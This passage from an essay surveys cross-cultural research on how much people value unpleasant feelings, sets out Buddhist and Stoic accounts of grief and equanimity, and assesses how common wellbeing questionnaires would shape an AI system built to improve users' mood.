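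The researchers expected differences in how much people valued independence to explain why Americans and Chinese had different ideals, but these values accounted for only about 5% of the gap. The language people answer in may also matter. In an earlier study in the same paper, of 137 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area, the ideal gap between pleasant and unpleasant feelings was 2.28 for Chinese Americans who answered in English and 1.31 for those who answered in Chinese. They chose the language themselves, so the difference may come from the people rather than the language.

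To test whether ideals affect experience, the team showed American and Hong Kong students television clips. According to Stanford News (2015), the students imagined themselves as the contestants. The team told half of them to focus on the positive but not the negative, and the other half to focus on both. Those who focused only on the positive had fewer mixed emotions, but only during a pleasant clip. The instructions may have directed students' attention without changing what they wanted to feel.

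*Cultural Differences in Mixed Emotions* describes another study that found the same limit. Japanese people reported more mixed emotions than Americans in mostly pleasant situations, but not in mostly unpleasant ones. In the week-long student study, only about 13% of the signals came while people were doing something unpleasant. This research is therefore mainly about good moments with some bad in them, and provides little evidence about whether someone in mourning wants to be cheered up.

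### Does feeling bad do the same harm everywhere?

Many studies have linked unpleasant feelings to illness and earlier death, but Nakagawa, Hueluer and Horn (2023) note in *Do Positive Affect and Loneliness Predict Longevity Across Cultures?* that most of the evidence comes from Western countries. In *Just How Bad Negative Affect Is for Your Health Depends on Culture*, Curhan, Sims and colleagues (2014) compared paired surveys from the United States and Japan and found that unpleasant feelings were more strongly linked to poor health among Americans than among Japanese.

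Biological measures show a similar pattern. *Culture, inequality, and health* describes research by Miyamoto and colleagues on interleukin-6, a protein involved in inflammation. Levels were higher in Americans who felt bad more often, but not in Japanese people who did. In another study, the link between unpleasant feelings and the daily rhythm of cortisol, a stress hormone, also differed between the two countries. Young, who reported on that study for the British Psychological Society, cautions that attitudes toward emotion may not explain the difference. The two groups might, for example, differ in how well they regulate their emotions.

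The pattern also appears with stress, although the evidence depends on statistical adjustments. *Emotion suppression differentially moderates the link between stress and cardiovascular disease risk* (2025) reports a correlation between stress and cardiovascular risk of .18 in Americans and −.03 in Japanese people, after adjusting for age, sex, smoking, drinking, education and medication. Without those adjustments, the correlations were .07 and −.08, and neither was clearly different from zero.

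Americans and Japanese people differ in diet and medical care as well as in how they view sadness. A questionnaire that captured unpleasant feelings less accurately in Japan could also make their link with health look weaker there. Nakagawa and colleagues found some evidence against this problem in other surveys of 1,663 people from each country, where short measures of pleasant and unpleasant feeling worked the same way in both.

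Comparing individuals gives more direct evidence about attitudes. Clobert and colleagues report that in Luong, Wagner and Riediger (2016), the link between unpleasant emotions and health depended on how appropriate or helpful people thought those emotions were. Koopmann-Holm likewise told Santa Clara Magazine, in *The Heart of Compassion*, that people who want to avoid feeling bad have worse mental health. But poor mental health could instead cause that desire, since people who often feel terrible have more reason to want to avoid it.

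Koopmann-Holm and Tsai cite contrary evidence from a study of bereaved Americans, in which those who ignored or suppressed painful thoughts and feelings had better mental and physical health. They suggest that this way of coping worked because it fits American values, but a study of Americans alone can't show that.

Ways of handling feelings may also work better in some places than others. *Emotion regulation and mental health across cultures* (2025) combined 249 articles covering 150,474 people in 37 countries or regions. It examined reappraisal (thinking about a situation differently to feel differently) and suppression (hiding what one feels). Reappraisal was more closely tied to good mental health in cultures that are more competitive, more tolerant of uncertainty and more focused on the short term. Suppression was more closely tied to poor mental health in competitive cultures and in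 those more permissive about enjoying life. A chatbot that always suggests looking on the bright side may therefore help some populations more than others, though these findings are again correlations.

### Some sadness is different from depression

Valuing some sadness is different from valuing depression. Someone can want to be sad at a funeral and still be desperate to escape a depression that has lasted for months. This research gives no grounds for withholding help from people who are ill. Sims and colleagues excluded anyone who reported psychiatric symptoms from their study of Bay Area adults. The German students were more accepting of unpleasant feelings than the Americans, but they still wanted to avoid such feelings much more often than they wanted to have them.

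The boundary between grief and illness is disputed. Fradera describes an argument over whether the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, should treat depressive symptoms after bereavement as a disorder. European doctors objected that deep sadness can be healthy.

The health studies also don't show that discomfort is good for people. If unpleasant feelings are less strongly linked with illness in Japan, they may at most do less harm there, and even that is uncertain because illness also makes people feel bad. The evidence counts against the discomfort assumption as a general rule, since people sometimes want an unpleasant feeling and its link with health varies. But a system can't use this evidence to identify which of its users would be better off left sad.

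A system can't tell whether people want help with an unpleasant feeling from how much distress they show. Yeung, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Societal Progress Muting the Expressivity of Negative Emotions?*, asked 12,549 people in 48 nations how often they felt and expressed various emotions. People tended to show unpleasant emotions less often than they felt them. The size of this gap depended on a society's trust, fairness and level of development, not on whether it was individualistic or collectivistic. A larger sample of 19,690 people in 65 nations gave the same results. Someone who mentions a loss only briefly may be at peace with their sadness, or may be hiding much of it and want help.

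## Buddhist and Stoic accounts of suffering

Surveys can measure how much people mind feeling bad, but not whether they are right to mind it. Buddhist and Stoic teachers addressed the second question, holding that much distress comes from how people respond to events rather than from the events themselves. Both groups taught that training can end this distress, and neither proposed to end it by supplying more pleasant feelings.

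The Buddha taught in northern India around the fifth century BCE, and the Theravada school preserved his discourses in Pali, an early Indian language. Other Buddhist schools interpret some of them differently. Zeno of Citium founded Stoicism in Athens around 300 BCE, and Chrysippus, the third head of the school, worked out its theory of emotion in detail. Very little early Stoic writing survives, so most readers learn about Stoicism from Seneca, who advised the emperor Nero, and Epictetus, a former slave who taught philosophy.

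### Dukkha, feeling and craving

Translators usually render the Pali word *dukkha* as "suffering", but it covers more than pain. In his first discourse the Buddha set out four noble truths: that there is dukkha, that it arises from craving, that it can end, and that a path of training leads to its end. His examples include ageing, death, losing what one loves and not getting what one wants. Another discourse names three kinds:

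- The dukkha of pain, such as toothache.
- The dukkha of change. Even a good holiday has it, because the holiday will end.
- The dukkha of conditioned things. Anything that depends on causes, including one's own body and mind, will fail a person who counts on it to stay as it is.

Someone can therefore be in an excellent mood and still be subject to dukkha. A mood rating would detect only the dukkha of pain.

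Feeling-tone (*vedanā*) is the pleasantness, unpleasantness or neutrality of an experience as it arises. It corresponds roughly to valence and doesn't include arousal, so excitement and calm have the same feeling-tone. The Buddha described a sequence in which the senses meet an object, a feeling-tone arises, and craving follows, which then becomes clinging. Craving (*taṇhā*, literally "thirst") can be for pleasure, for existence or for non-existence, and many teachers count the wish to be rid of a feeling as craving for non-existence. People can't choose whether a burn hurts, so training aims to keep the pain from leading to craving.

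### The two arrows

The best-known account of that step is a short discourse to monks, *The Arrow* (Samyutta Nikaya 36.6). The Buddha points out that a trained disciple and an untrained person both have pleasant, painful and neutral feelings, and asks what distinguishes them. He answers by following a painful feeling through the untrained person:

1. Pain comes.
2. The person grieves, laments and beats their breast. They now have two pains, one physical and one mental, as if an archer had shot them and then immediately shot them again.
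3. They resist the pain, and resisting becomes a habit.
4. They turn to sensual pleasure, because they know of no other escape from pain. This feeds another habit, the craving for pleasant feelings.
5. They don't see how feelings arise and pass away, or what their attractions and drawbacks are. So they stay ignorant even about neutral feelings.

The trained disciple feels the same pain, the first arrow, but not the second arrow of distress. He doesn't lament or resist the pain, and has no need to escape into pleasure. In another discourse, a stone splinter pierces the Buddha's foot, and he is in severe pain but not distressed.

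The turn to pleasure is the step most relevant to attempts to cheer people up. Someone who gets through a bad evening by watching comedies feels better, but on this account they also become a little less able to bear pain without a comedy. The trained disciple also has pleasant feelings but doesn't depend on them to escape pain, so the Buddha isn't condemning pleasure itself.

Readers can easily mistake which arrow grief belongs to. Nyanaponika's translation, *Sallatha Sutta*, adds "bodily" in brackets to describe the first pain, and Tan (2003), in *Sall'atthena Sutta*, also takes the discourse to be about bodily and mental pain. On that reading, sorrow is the second arrow. Many modern teachers instead treat sadness after a death as the first arrow and what people add to it, such as self-blame, as the second. Their version is gentler and probably more useful to a beginner, but the Buddha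 made the more radical promise of an end to sorrow itself.

### Equanimity and its counterfeit

Equanimity (*upekkhā*) is an even mind toward pleasant and unpleasant experience. Pali texts sometimes use the same word for a neutral feeling-tone, but the two differ, since a person can be equanimous while their tooth hurts.

Buddhists also cultivate equanimity toward other people, along with loving-kindness (wishing them happiness), compassion (wishing them free of suffering) and gladness at their good fortune. Buddhaghosa, a fifth-century commentator who worked in Sri Lanka, gave each attitude a "far enemy", which is its opposite, and a "near enemy", which is easily mistaken for it.

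| Attitude | Near enemy | Far enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Loving-kindness | Greedy attachment | Ill will |
| Compassion | Sorrow | Cruelty |
| Gladness | Worldly merriment | Aversion |
| Equanimity | Indifference born of ignorance | Greed and resentment |

An indifferent guest at a funeral may look as calm as an equanimous one, but only because he hasn't taken in what the death means to anyone. The equanimous guest has taken it in and wishes the family well, knowing that wishing can't undo the death. If someone needs a lift home, he will probably be the one to offer it.

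Sorrow is the near enemy of compassion for a similar reason. A friend who breaks down over the mourner's loss seems to care a great deal, but then needs comfort too.

### Stoic emotions as judgements

The Stoics explained distress through judgement. In their account, the mind receives an impression, for instance that something terrible has happened, and can accept it (which they called assent), reject it or suspend judgement. Epictetus, in *The Handbook*, tells his students that people are disturbed by their opinions about events rather than by the events themselves. He argues that if death were terrible, Socrates would have found it so. This is a weak argument about death, but Socrates' calm does show that a person can face death without judging it terrible.

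The Stoics used the term "passion" (*pathos*) for a mistaken judgement of this kind and the impulse that comes with it. Katja Vogt, who has written on anger and revenge in Seneca, avoids translating the term as "affection" because that word suggests something that merely happens to a person, whereas the Stoics thought passions depended on active assent.

In *The Emotions as Value Judgements in Chrysippus*, the historian of philosophy Richard Sorabji explains that for Chrysippus every passion contains two judgements, that something good or bad is at hand and that a certain reaction is appropriate. A person in distress judges that something bad is present and that it is right to feel a sinking, which the Stoics located in the chest. A person in fear judges that something bad is coming and that it is right to avoid it.

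Separating the two judgements helps explain why many people stop grieving a death long before they stop thinking it was terrible. If grief were only the judgement that something bad had happened, it should last as long as that judgement does. On Sorabji's reading, Chrysippus answered that grief fades because the other judgement, that sinking is the right reaction, fades.

### First movements

People flinch, blush and cry before they have judged anything, which looks like a problem for this theory. Seneca dealt with it in *On Anger*, which Sorabji translates in *Seneca's Defence First Movements as Answering Posidonius*. Seneca separates three stages:

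- The first movement is involuntary. The appearance of an injury jolts the mind, and the body may react too.
- The second is a judgement that one has suffered an injury and that revenge is appropriate. It needs assent, and the person can still take it back.
- The third is out of control. The person wants revenge whether or not it is appropriate.

Seneca's examples of first movements include shivering under cold water, dizziness at a steep drop, the sadness a passer-by picks up from a crowd of mourners, and the way even the bravest soldier turns pale as he arms himself. Wise people have first movements too. Seneca thought familiarity might weaken them, but reason can't prevent them, so tears at a graveside can be entirely innocent.

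Sorabji thinks the distinction has practical value because someone whose knees are knocking can steady themselves by thinking that this is only a shock and not yet fear. Plutarch, a Greek writer who disliked the Stoics, called it wordplay. He complained that when their own tears and trembling refuted them, they renamed distress a "bite". But the distinction is more than verbal if it affects what people do, and a person who waits between the jolt and the judgement may act differently from one who doesn't.

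### Good feelings and preferred indifferents

The Stoics' ideal person, the sage, has no passions but isn't numb. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Seneca* (2007), the sage has "good feelings" in place of three of the four basic passions.

| What the person judges | Passion | Good feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Something good is present | Pleasure | Joy |
| Something good is coming | Desire | Wishing |
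| Something bad is coming | Fear | Caution |
| Something bad is present | Distress | None |

The Stoics recognized no good feeling corresponding to distress because of what they counted as bad. Reed (2017), in *The objects of Stoic εὐπάθειαι*, argues that good feelings concern only virtue and vice. A sage has no vice, so nothing truly bad is ever present in the sage's own life. Other people's vices remain, but Seneca said that a wise person doesn't feel bad about them because a cheerful face gives people hope.

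The Stoics called everything apart from virtue and vice "indifferent", including health, wealth, reputation, pain and life itself, meaning that it doesn't make a life good or bad. But most Stoics also held that some indifferents, such as health, are "preferred", and that people should normally pursue them. In *Stoic Indifference*, Sorabji explains this with the Stoics' own comparison to an archer, who does everything possible to hit the target but succeeds, in the sense that counts, by aiming well. Similarly, a doctor who treats a patient skilfully has done well even if the patient dies.

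The Stoics thought they had a duty to work hard for other people's lives and welfare, even though they called these things "indifferent". But they denied that failing at this through no fault of one's own is a real evil.

Hardly anyone meets this standard, and the Stoics themselves joked that sages were rarer than the phoenix. For everyone else, some distress can be useful. When Socrates convinced the young aristocrat Alcibiades that he had a bad character, Alcibiades wept. In the Stoic view, Alcibiades was right that something bad was present. Sorabji argues that a beginner's sinking feeling may be appropriate if it spurs improvement, although it is never appropriate in itself.

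### One bereavement in both accounts

Suppose the mourner finds her father's reading glasses in a coat pocket on the evening after his funeral.

A Buddhist teacher would start with the woman's painful feeling. Her throat tightens and her stomach drops. Then she thinks that this can't have happened, or that she can't stand it, and she wants the feeling to stop, so she pours a glass of wine. The wine works for an hour or two, and the next time she finds something of his she will want wine again.

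Training would teach her to notice the pang as painful and watch it change, without pushing it away or adding to it. Forcing herself not to cry wouldn't help, because that is also a way of resisting. She would also reflect that her father was always going to die. The *Salla Sutta*, in Thanissaro's translation, compares human lives to a potter's clay vessels, which all end up broken. If she completed the training, she would no longer grieve, but she could still notice that he was gone. One discourse reports that after his two chief disciples died, the Buddha said the assembly seemed empty to him, and that he felt no sorrow.

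A Stoic would call the same tightness and tears a first movement, which is not yet a mistake. She then assents to two thoughts, that something terrible has happened to her and that she ought to be crushed by it. A strict Stoic would have her question both. Her father's life was a preferred indifferent, so she was right to nurse him through the winter. She did it well, and his death doesn't change that. Epictetus tells people to prepare for such losses, and he also uses the example of a clay pot. Someone who remembers that a favorite pot is a pot won't be upset when it breaks, and someone kissing a wife or child should likewise remember that they are kissing a human being.

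Both teachers would say that she has added something to the pain. The Buddhist would call it craving, a habit deeper than opinion that arguments alone won't change, while the Stoic would call it an opinion, which she can examine and drop. In practice the two views are closer than that suggests, because Seneca knew that people can't always drop an opinion by deciding to. He was sure that it didn't matter what carriage he rode in, but he still blushed when people saw him in a shabby one. He concluded that people have to rehearse a truth many times before they can live by it.

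### What a consoler should aim at

Cicero, a Roman statesman who was not a Stoic but knew the school well, had reason to compare methods of consolation. His daughter died in 45 BCE, and he found himself sobbing alone in the woods. He read every philosopher he could find on grief and later summarized their advice, in a passage that Sorabji translates in *Stoic Indifference*:

- Cleanthes, who led the Stoics before Chrysippus, taught mourners that their loss was not an evil at all.
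- Aristotle's followers taught that it was not a great evil.
- Epicurus turned the mourner's attention from bad things to good ones.
- The Cyrenaics, a school that prized pleasure, showed that nothing unexpected had happened.
- Chrysippus set out to remove the mourner's belief that grieving was a duty.

Cicero thought Cleanthes' method was useless because only a sage could believe that the death of a child was no evil, and sages need no consolation. He also thought that grief was the wrong time for a lesson. He considered Chrysippus' method the soundest but hard to use on someone who is grieving, since it means proving to them that they grieve because they think they should. He concluded that a consoler must wait for the right time and find out which remedy the person can accept. When he had to console himself, he tried all the remedies together.

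Seneca used Chrysippus' approach in his *Consolation to Marcia*, addressed to a woman who had mourned her son for three years. He suggested that she was ashamed to stop mourning and that she was neglecting people who were still alive, but he didn't try to convince her that the death was trivial.

In a famous Buddhist story of consolation, Kisa Gotami, carrying her dead child, begged the Buddha for medicine. He asked her to bring him a mustard seed from a house where nobody had ever died. She went from door to door, found no such house, and let the child go. Cicero observed that the thought "you are not the only one" often helps, but that some people reject it. The errand may have helped Kisa Gotami more than those words would have, because she heard about each death from the bereaved family.

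In both traditions, a good helper stays steady. Epictetus advises his students to sympathize with a weeping person in words, and even to lament with them, but not to lament inwardly. The advice sounds insincere, and a mourner who found out might feel deceived. A Buddhist helper has less need to pretend, because compassion in Buddhism is a sincere wish for the other person's suffering to end, and the helper can have that wish without feeling the sorrow.

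These helpers would learn little from asking the mourner to rate her mood before and after the conversation. A comedy would raise the rating, but on the Buddhist account it would also strengthen the habit of avoiding pain. Good teaching could lower the rating. Socrates made Alcibiades cry, and according to Sorabji, Epictetus considered a lesson a failure unless his students felt agony about the state of their characters. A rating of calm also could not distinguish equanimity from indifference that resembles it.

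Mood is relevant to both traditions because both promise less distress in the end. A record of someone's distress over ten years would capture part of what the traditions aim for, but it wouldn't show whether the person had become wiser or had just faced little hardship.

Neither tradition supports the arousal assumption. Energetic rapture appears in Buddhist meditation but gives way to equanimity in the deeper stages. Calm isn't necessarily the best feeling to produce either, because people can cling to it as easily as to excitement. Neither tradition values suffering for its own sake. The Buddha starved himself as a young ascetic but stopped because it didn't lead to awakening, and the Stoics classed pain among the things people should normally avoid. Both traditions accept half of the discomfort assumption, that distress is worth ending, but reject the other half, that the way to end it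 is to make the unpleasant feeling go away as soon as possible.

### Passivity under injustice

A person who has learned not to mind injustice may see no reason to fight it. Some of Epictetus' advice raises this worry. He asks why it should matter to you, if a bad man takes your property, whom the giver used to demand it back. He also tells a slave owner that it is better for the slave to be bad than for the owner to be unhappy, and in that passage he doesn't ask whether anyone should own slaves.

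Seneca considered the objection that a good man would be angry if he saw his father murdered and his mother raped. He replied that the man would defend and avenge them because it is right, and would not need anger to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seneca thought moderate passion made about as much sense as moderate insanity.

Sorabji rejects the Stoic theory of value but finds it useful when acting justly requires sacrifice. He thinks it is better to pursue justice because one wants other people to be treated fairly. But when the sacrifice is so great that this wish no longer motivates someone, the wish to be a just person may be enough to keep them going.

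Buddhists reply that equanimity belongs with compassion, which is the wish for others' suffering to end. B. R. Ambedkar, who led India's Dalits (the people whom the caste system treats as untouchable), converted to Buddhism in 1956 with several hundred thousand followers, as a revolt against caste. Yet he also doubted that the four noble truths were part of the Buddha's original teaching because he thought they left people without hope, so he evidently took the objection seriously himself.

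So neither theory implies that people should put up with injustice. Whether years of practice make them less likely to resist it is an empirical question that can't be settled from scripture.

### Grief as a fitting response

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum accepts the Stoic view that emotions are judgements of value but denies that grief is a mistaken judgement. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), which begins with the death of her mother, she argues that people who grieve recognize how much someone outside their control mattered to them. If her mother was as important to her life as she believed, her grief was accurate and it would have been a mistake to feel none.

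Sorabji agrees that people should treat the welfare of those they love as much more than a preferred indifferent, even though that exposes them to desolation. He also quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who accused the Stoics of "lethal high-mindedness". Epictetus defended the Stoic view by arguing that caring about indifferents makes people compete for them, until they wish their own relatives dead. This may be true of families quarrelling over an inheritance, but it hardly applies to a daughter who misses her father.

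A better reply is to drop the claim that nothing bad has happened and ask only what follows from the loss. Sorabji points out that Chrysippus offered to treat people who rejected Stoic values, since he could leave their view of the loss alone and question only whether their reaction was appropriate. The mourner can believe that her father's death is a terrible loss and still doubt that laughing at dinner would betray him. Some scholars think Seneca recommended moderate grief in his consolations, while others think he only allowed for first movements or was leading his readers by stages to give up grief entirely.

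*Stoic Emotion*, a 2000 conference paper, extends the reply by arguing that the remoteness and austerity of Stoic heroes belong to the tradition's stories and are not central to its theory of good emotion. If so, a modern Stoic could drop the ideal of the unmoved father and keep most of the psychology.

Buddhists can accept that the dead person was important. They say that everyone who is born will die, and that grief includes a demand that this one person be an exception. Many mourners would deny making this demand. They know that people die, and they are sad because they loved this person. Nussbaum's objection still holds in their case, and it counts against the ideal of a life without sorrow in both traditions. It does not refute the more modest claim that people often add avoidable misery to their sorrow.

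### From training to mood technique

Jon Kabat-Zinn began teaching mindfulness to hospital patients in Massachusetts in 1979, and the founders of cognitive therapy credited the Stoics with the idea that thoughts cause distress. Both treatments help many people, but critics object that popular versions keep the exercises and drop their purpose. An app that offers ten minutes of breathing to make sadness go away teaches people to resist sadness, and the Buddha described such resistance as part of the problem. Similarly, a trader who uses a Stoic maxim to stay calm while cheating his clients is not pursuing virtue, which is the purpose of Stoic practice.

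Stoic techniques were always easy to use without accepting Stoic doctrine. Epictetus recommended thinking of an irritating crowd as a festival. The poet Ovid used the same kind of relabelling for love affairs, advising readers to describe a lover's features kindly if they hoped to seduce the person and unkindly if they hoped to get over them. Sorabji sees this separability as a strength, because people can use the methods to deal with emotions they don't want without agreeing that they should want none.

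Borrowing from Buddhist or Stoic practice does harm mainly when someone judges the whole practice by how it makes people feel that day. In one experiment, eight weeks of meditation classes changed how much people wanted to be calm, but didn't make them any calmer than they would otherwise have been.

### What Christians and Buddhists want to feel

In that experiment, reported in *Buddhist-inspired meditation increases the value of calm*, Koopmann-Holm, Sze and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned people to a meditation class, an improvisational theater class or no class. The meditation classes did not change how much people wanted excitement. A further study ruled out the possibility that participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers expected.

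The experiment followed up *Good feelings in Christianity and Buddhism* (Tsai, Miao and Seppala, 2007), which predicted that Christianity would value excitement more than Buddhism does, and calm less. Tsai and colleagues first compared the ideal affect of Christian and Buddhist practitioners and found the predicted difference. *Not all Collectivisms are Equal*, by Ruby, Falk and colleagues, reports that the difference remained after the researchers controlled for actual affect, temperament and cultural orientation, so Buddhists' calmer dispositions or closer ties to Asian cultures do not fully explain it.

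*The religious shaping of feeling* (Tsai, Koopmann-Holm and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers then analyzed texts. A computer program found words for excited and calm states in several translations of the Gospels and of popular Buddhist sutras. Trained coders read each passage and decided whether it encouraged readers to feel that state, discouraged them or did neither. The coding was needed because a passage warning against excitement also contains the word.

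Classical Christian and Buddhist texts used words for excited and calm states about equally often, but the Christian texts encouraged excited states more. The chapter mentions no such difference for calm states. The contrast was clearer in best-selling self-help books, where Christian books encouraged excited states more and calm states less than Buddhist books did. These books are recent and may reflect modern American ideals as well as religious ones.

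The findings concern pleasant feelings, whereas the Buddha's teaching is mostly about painful ones. Koopmann-Holm and colleagues acknowledge that Christians and Buddhists differ less clearly in how they value unpleasant states such as fear and dullness. A reader of *The Arrow* might have expected a clearer difference there.

Inferring what people want from what their scriptures teach is risky. In *Christians and Buddhists Are Comparably Happy on Twitter*, Chen and Huang (2019) counted emotional words in the posts of 10,000 Christians and 10,000 Buddhists in the United States, and in the sacred texts of both religions. The Buddhist texts contained many more positive words than the Bible, and fewer negative ones. The users differed slightly in the opposite direction, with positive words making up 8.2% of what Christians wrote and 7.5% of what Buddhists wrote. Chen and Huang identified users'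 religion from the accounts they followed, and posts show what people express rather than what they want to feel.

European Americans' stronger preference for calm in the pooled survey data is also surprising, since most of them have a Christian background, while Buddhism has shaped East Asia for well over a thousand years. Many people in both regions practice no religion, and those who do may never have read the texts that scholars analyze.

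Moral teaching can be evidence that people did not already live by it. Seneca wrote to Marcia urging her to moderate her grief because she had been mourning her son for three years, so his letter suggests that Roman mothers did mourn their sons.

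## Measuring wellbeing across cultures

Developers who want an AI system to improve wellbeing have to measure it, and they will usually borrow an existing questionnaire. Researchers designed most of these for surveys and clinics, not for training AI, so it matters which feelings each one leaves out.

### Which feelings the common scales reward

The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), which Watson, Clark and Tellegen published in 1988, is one of the most widely used measures of mood. Its positive half has ten words: active, alert, attentive, determined, enthusiastic, excited, inspired, interested, proud and strong. People rate how much they feel each one from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (extremely), so totals for the positive half run from 10 to 50.

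Nearly all these words belong in the upper right of the map of feelings, where valence and arousal are both high. Some are not clearly pleasant, since a frightened firefighter can be alert, active and determined. Feeling calm or peaceful adds nothing to the score. Suppose Tom spends a contented fortnight fishing alone. He might rate "attentive" and "interested" 4 and the other eight words 2, for a total of 24, below the midpoint of 30. His contentment can show up only as a low negative affect score on the other half of the questionnaire. An extended version from 1994 includes "calm", "relaxed" and "at ease", but many researchers still use the original.

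The World Health Organization's WHO-5 index is more balanced. People say how often in the past two weeks they have:

- felt cheerful and in good spirits
- felt calm and relaxed
- felt active and vigorous
- woken up feeling fresh and rested
- had a daily life filled with things that interest them.

The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) scores each answer from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time) and multiplies the total by 4 to give a score out of 100. A score below 50 indicates low positive mental health. Calm and vigor are worth up to 20 points each. If Tom answered 4, 5, 1, 4 and 3, he would score 68, which is above the threshold. To get full marks, he would have to feel both relaxed and vigorous all of the time.

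None of the five items is about an unpleasant feeling, so sadness lowers the score only if it makes someone less cheerful, rested or interested. The OECD advises against reporting the items separately. A developer who followed that advice would see a user's score rise from 60 to 68 without knowing whether the user had become calmer or more energetic.

The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, measures how people judge their lives instead of how they feel. People rate their agreement with five statements from 1 to 7, including "I am satisfied with my life" and "The conditions of my life are excellent". A high score doesn't require feelings from any particular region of the map, so Tom could get full marks. But another statement is about having got the important things one wants, and cultures differ in how they regard that. *Happiness Maximization Is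 a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) points out that being satisfied can conflict with the Japanese value of constant self-improvement. Someone who believes they should always try harder may hesitate to agree that their life is close to ideal, however peaceful they feel.

Answers to the life ladder question are also judgements. The polling company Gallup asks people around the world to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them, and to say which step they are on. The *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by the answers. In a 2024 experiment with British adults, Nilsson and colleagues found that the ladder image made people think more about power and wealth than versions of the question without it. A contented person with little money could therefore choose a lower step than their feelings would suggest.

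Gallup measures feelings separately, by asking about the previous day. Its five positive questions cover feeling well rested, being treated with respect, smiling or laughing a lot, learning or doing something interesting, and enjoyment. The score is the percentage of "yes" answers. Someone who spent a quiet day fishing alone might say no to laughing and to learning something, and score 60. They would lose those points because they had no company and were doing something familiar, even if they were perfectly content.

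### The late arrival of calm

Researchers have often measured pleasant feelings without measuring calm. In a 2019 review of research on positive feelings and health, Pressman and colleagues noted that most studies ignored arousal. *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being* (Smith et al., 2025) lists low-arousal positive feelings, such as calm, among four things that existing surveys don't measure well. The other three concern relationships and social life.

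The OECD's first guidelines for national statistical offices, published in 2013, included only one pleasant feeling, happiness, in their short set of questions about emotions. The 2025 edition added calm. People now rate how happy, worried, calm and sad they felt yesterday, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time), so the questions cover pleasant and unpleasant feelings at both high and low arousal. The OECD cites research in which calm and peace overlapped less with life satisfaction than happiness did, so a question about calm adds more to what a life satisfaction question already measures.

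Calm makes up half of the positive score in the short version of these questions but only a quarter in the long version, which also covers joy and smiling or laughing. The OECD classes both of these as high in arousal, so a statistical office that uses the long version gets a measure tilted further toward high-arousal feelings.

To combine the answers, the OECD subtracts a person's average rating for unpleasant feelings from their average for pleasant ones, and calls the result affect balance. The guidelines describe unpleasant emotions as normal and even healthy, and recommend reporting the share of people whose balance is below zero, but every point of sadness still lowers the score. The OECD also suggests that affect balance smooths out cultural differences in reporting extreme emotions. It does so only partly because, like subtracting a person's average, it corrects for people who rate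 everything high but not for people who favor the ends of the scale.

For statistical offices with little survey space, the OECD recommends a core set of three questions. People rate their satisfaction with life, how worthwhile the things they do are, and their average pain, including emotional pain, over the past seven days. The OECD chose pain partly because questions about "yesterday" need large samples, and it says that pain is only one example of a feeling and does not represent them all. A developer who adopted the three questions as an objective would still build in the discomfort assumption, because the only feeling in the objective would be one to reduce, and a mourner's grief would count as a problem to fix.

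The OECD considers the "yesterday" questions unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people, because one person's yesterday may have been unusual and only a large group evens this out. An app with one user would need to ask on many different days to get a meaningful average.

### Making answers comparable

Most current guidance on comparing countries is practical. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) recommends scales from 0 to 10 with words only at the two ends, because translators struggle to translate labels such as "somewhat satisfied" consistently. It also recommends translating each question back into the original language as a check. Interviewers should ask about wellbeing early, before topics such as income or discrimination can influence the answers. They should also record how they reached people, since average wellbeing is higher in telephone interviews than in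 face-to-face ones.

Translation can change what a question means. When European statisticians asked people whether the things they did in life were worthwhile, some translations seemed to be about achievements, and others about whether life was futile. Mexico's statistical office avoided this problem by using the everyday phrase "vale la pena" (roughly, "is worth the trouble"). Gallup found in testing that people often misunderstood a question about feeling "content", and the OECD now suggests asking how often a person's mind is at ease.

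The OECD recommends that research on minority communities involve local people and give them control of the data. It warns against emphasizing individual achievement while neglecting things the community may value more, such as spirituality or connection to land.

The OECD also rules out proxy answers, in which one person reports on another's wellbeing. A chatbot that infers a user's wellbeing from the tone of their messages is making a similar guess. The guess may be good, but the advice on wording and translation applies only when people answer for themselves.

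Following the guidance makes answers easier to compare, but it can't ensure measurement equivalence. Even a well-translated question can still be about something that people in one country care about less than people in another.

### How satisfied people want to be

A wellbeing score is hard to interpret without knowing how high people want it to be. To study this, Krys and colleagues combined a survey of 7,167 people in 41 countries by Diener's team with their own survey of 12,819 people in 49 countries. Some countries appeared in both, and the combined analysis covers 66 countries, although the paper's abstract gives the total as 61.

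In both surveys, people completed the Satisfaction With Life Scale for themselves and then again as they thought an ideal or perfect person would. In the newer survey, 97% thought the ideal was to be at least a little happy, but only about 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the maximum but did not want to be happier.

In Germany and Iceland, about 85% of people thought the ideal was to be at least "very happy", while in Bhutan, Ghana, Japan, Nigeria and Pakistan, at least 70% chose a lower level. On the nine-point scale, the average ideal was 7.45 in northwestern Europe and 6.51 elsewhere.

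Krys and colleagues report this gap as d = 1.93, which is not directly comparable to the d of 0.32 between European Americans and East Asians in wanting excitement. They divided the gap by the spread among country averages, which vary much less than individuals do. If individual answers typically varied by 1.5 points, the same gap would be d = 0.6.

The researchers conclude that maximizing happiness is typical of WEIRD societies, meaning Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ones. A combined index of these features correlated .51 with ideal satisfaction after they controlled for actual satisfaction. But some WEIRD countries are striking exceptions. Of the 49 countries ranked, Australia has the fourth-lowest ideal satisfaction, just above Japan, Bhutan and Nigeria, and the United States ranks next to China. Ideal satisfaction is highest in northwestern and central Europe,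 so the study doesn't support the common idea that Americans are unusual in wanting to be as happy as possible.

Ideal and actual satisfaction were closely correlated across countries (.68 in Diener's data and .83 in the newer survey). People may lower their ideals to fit the lives they have. If so, a modest ideal could be a sign of hardship rather than a cultural preference, and a government or an app would be wrong to treat it as a reason to do less. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because people in Latin America were about as satisfied as northwestern Europeans but had lower ideals.

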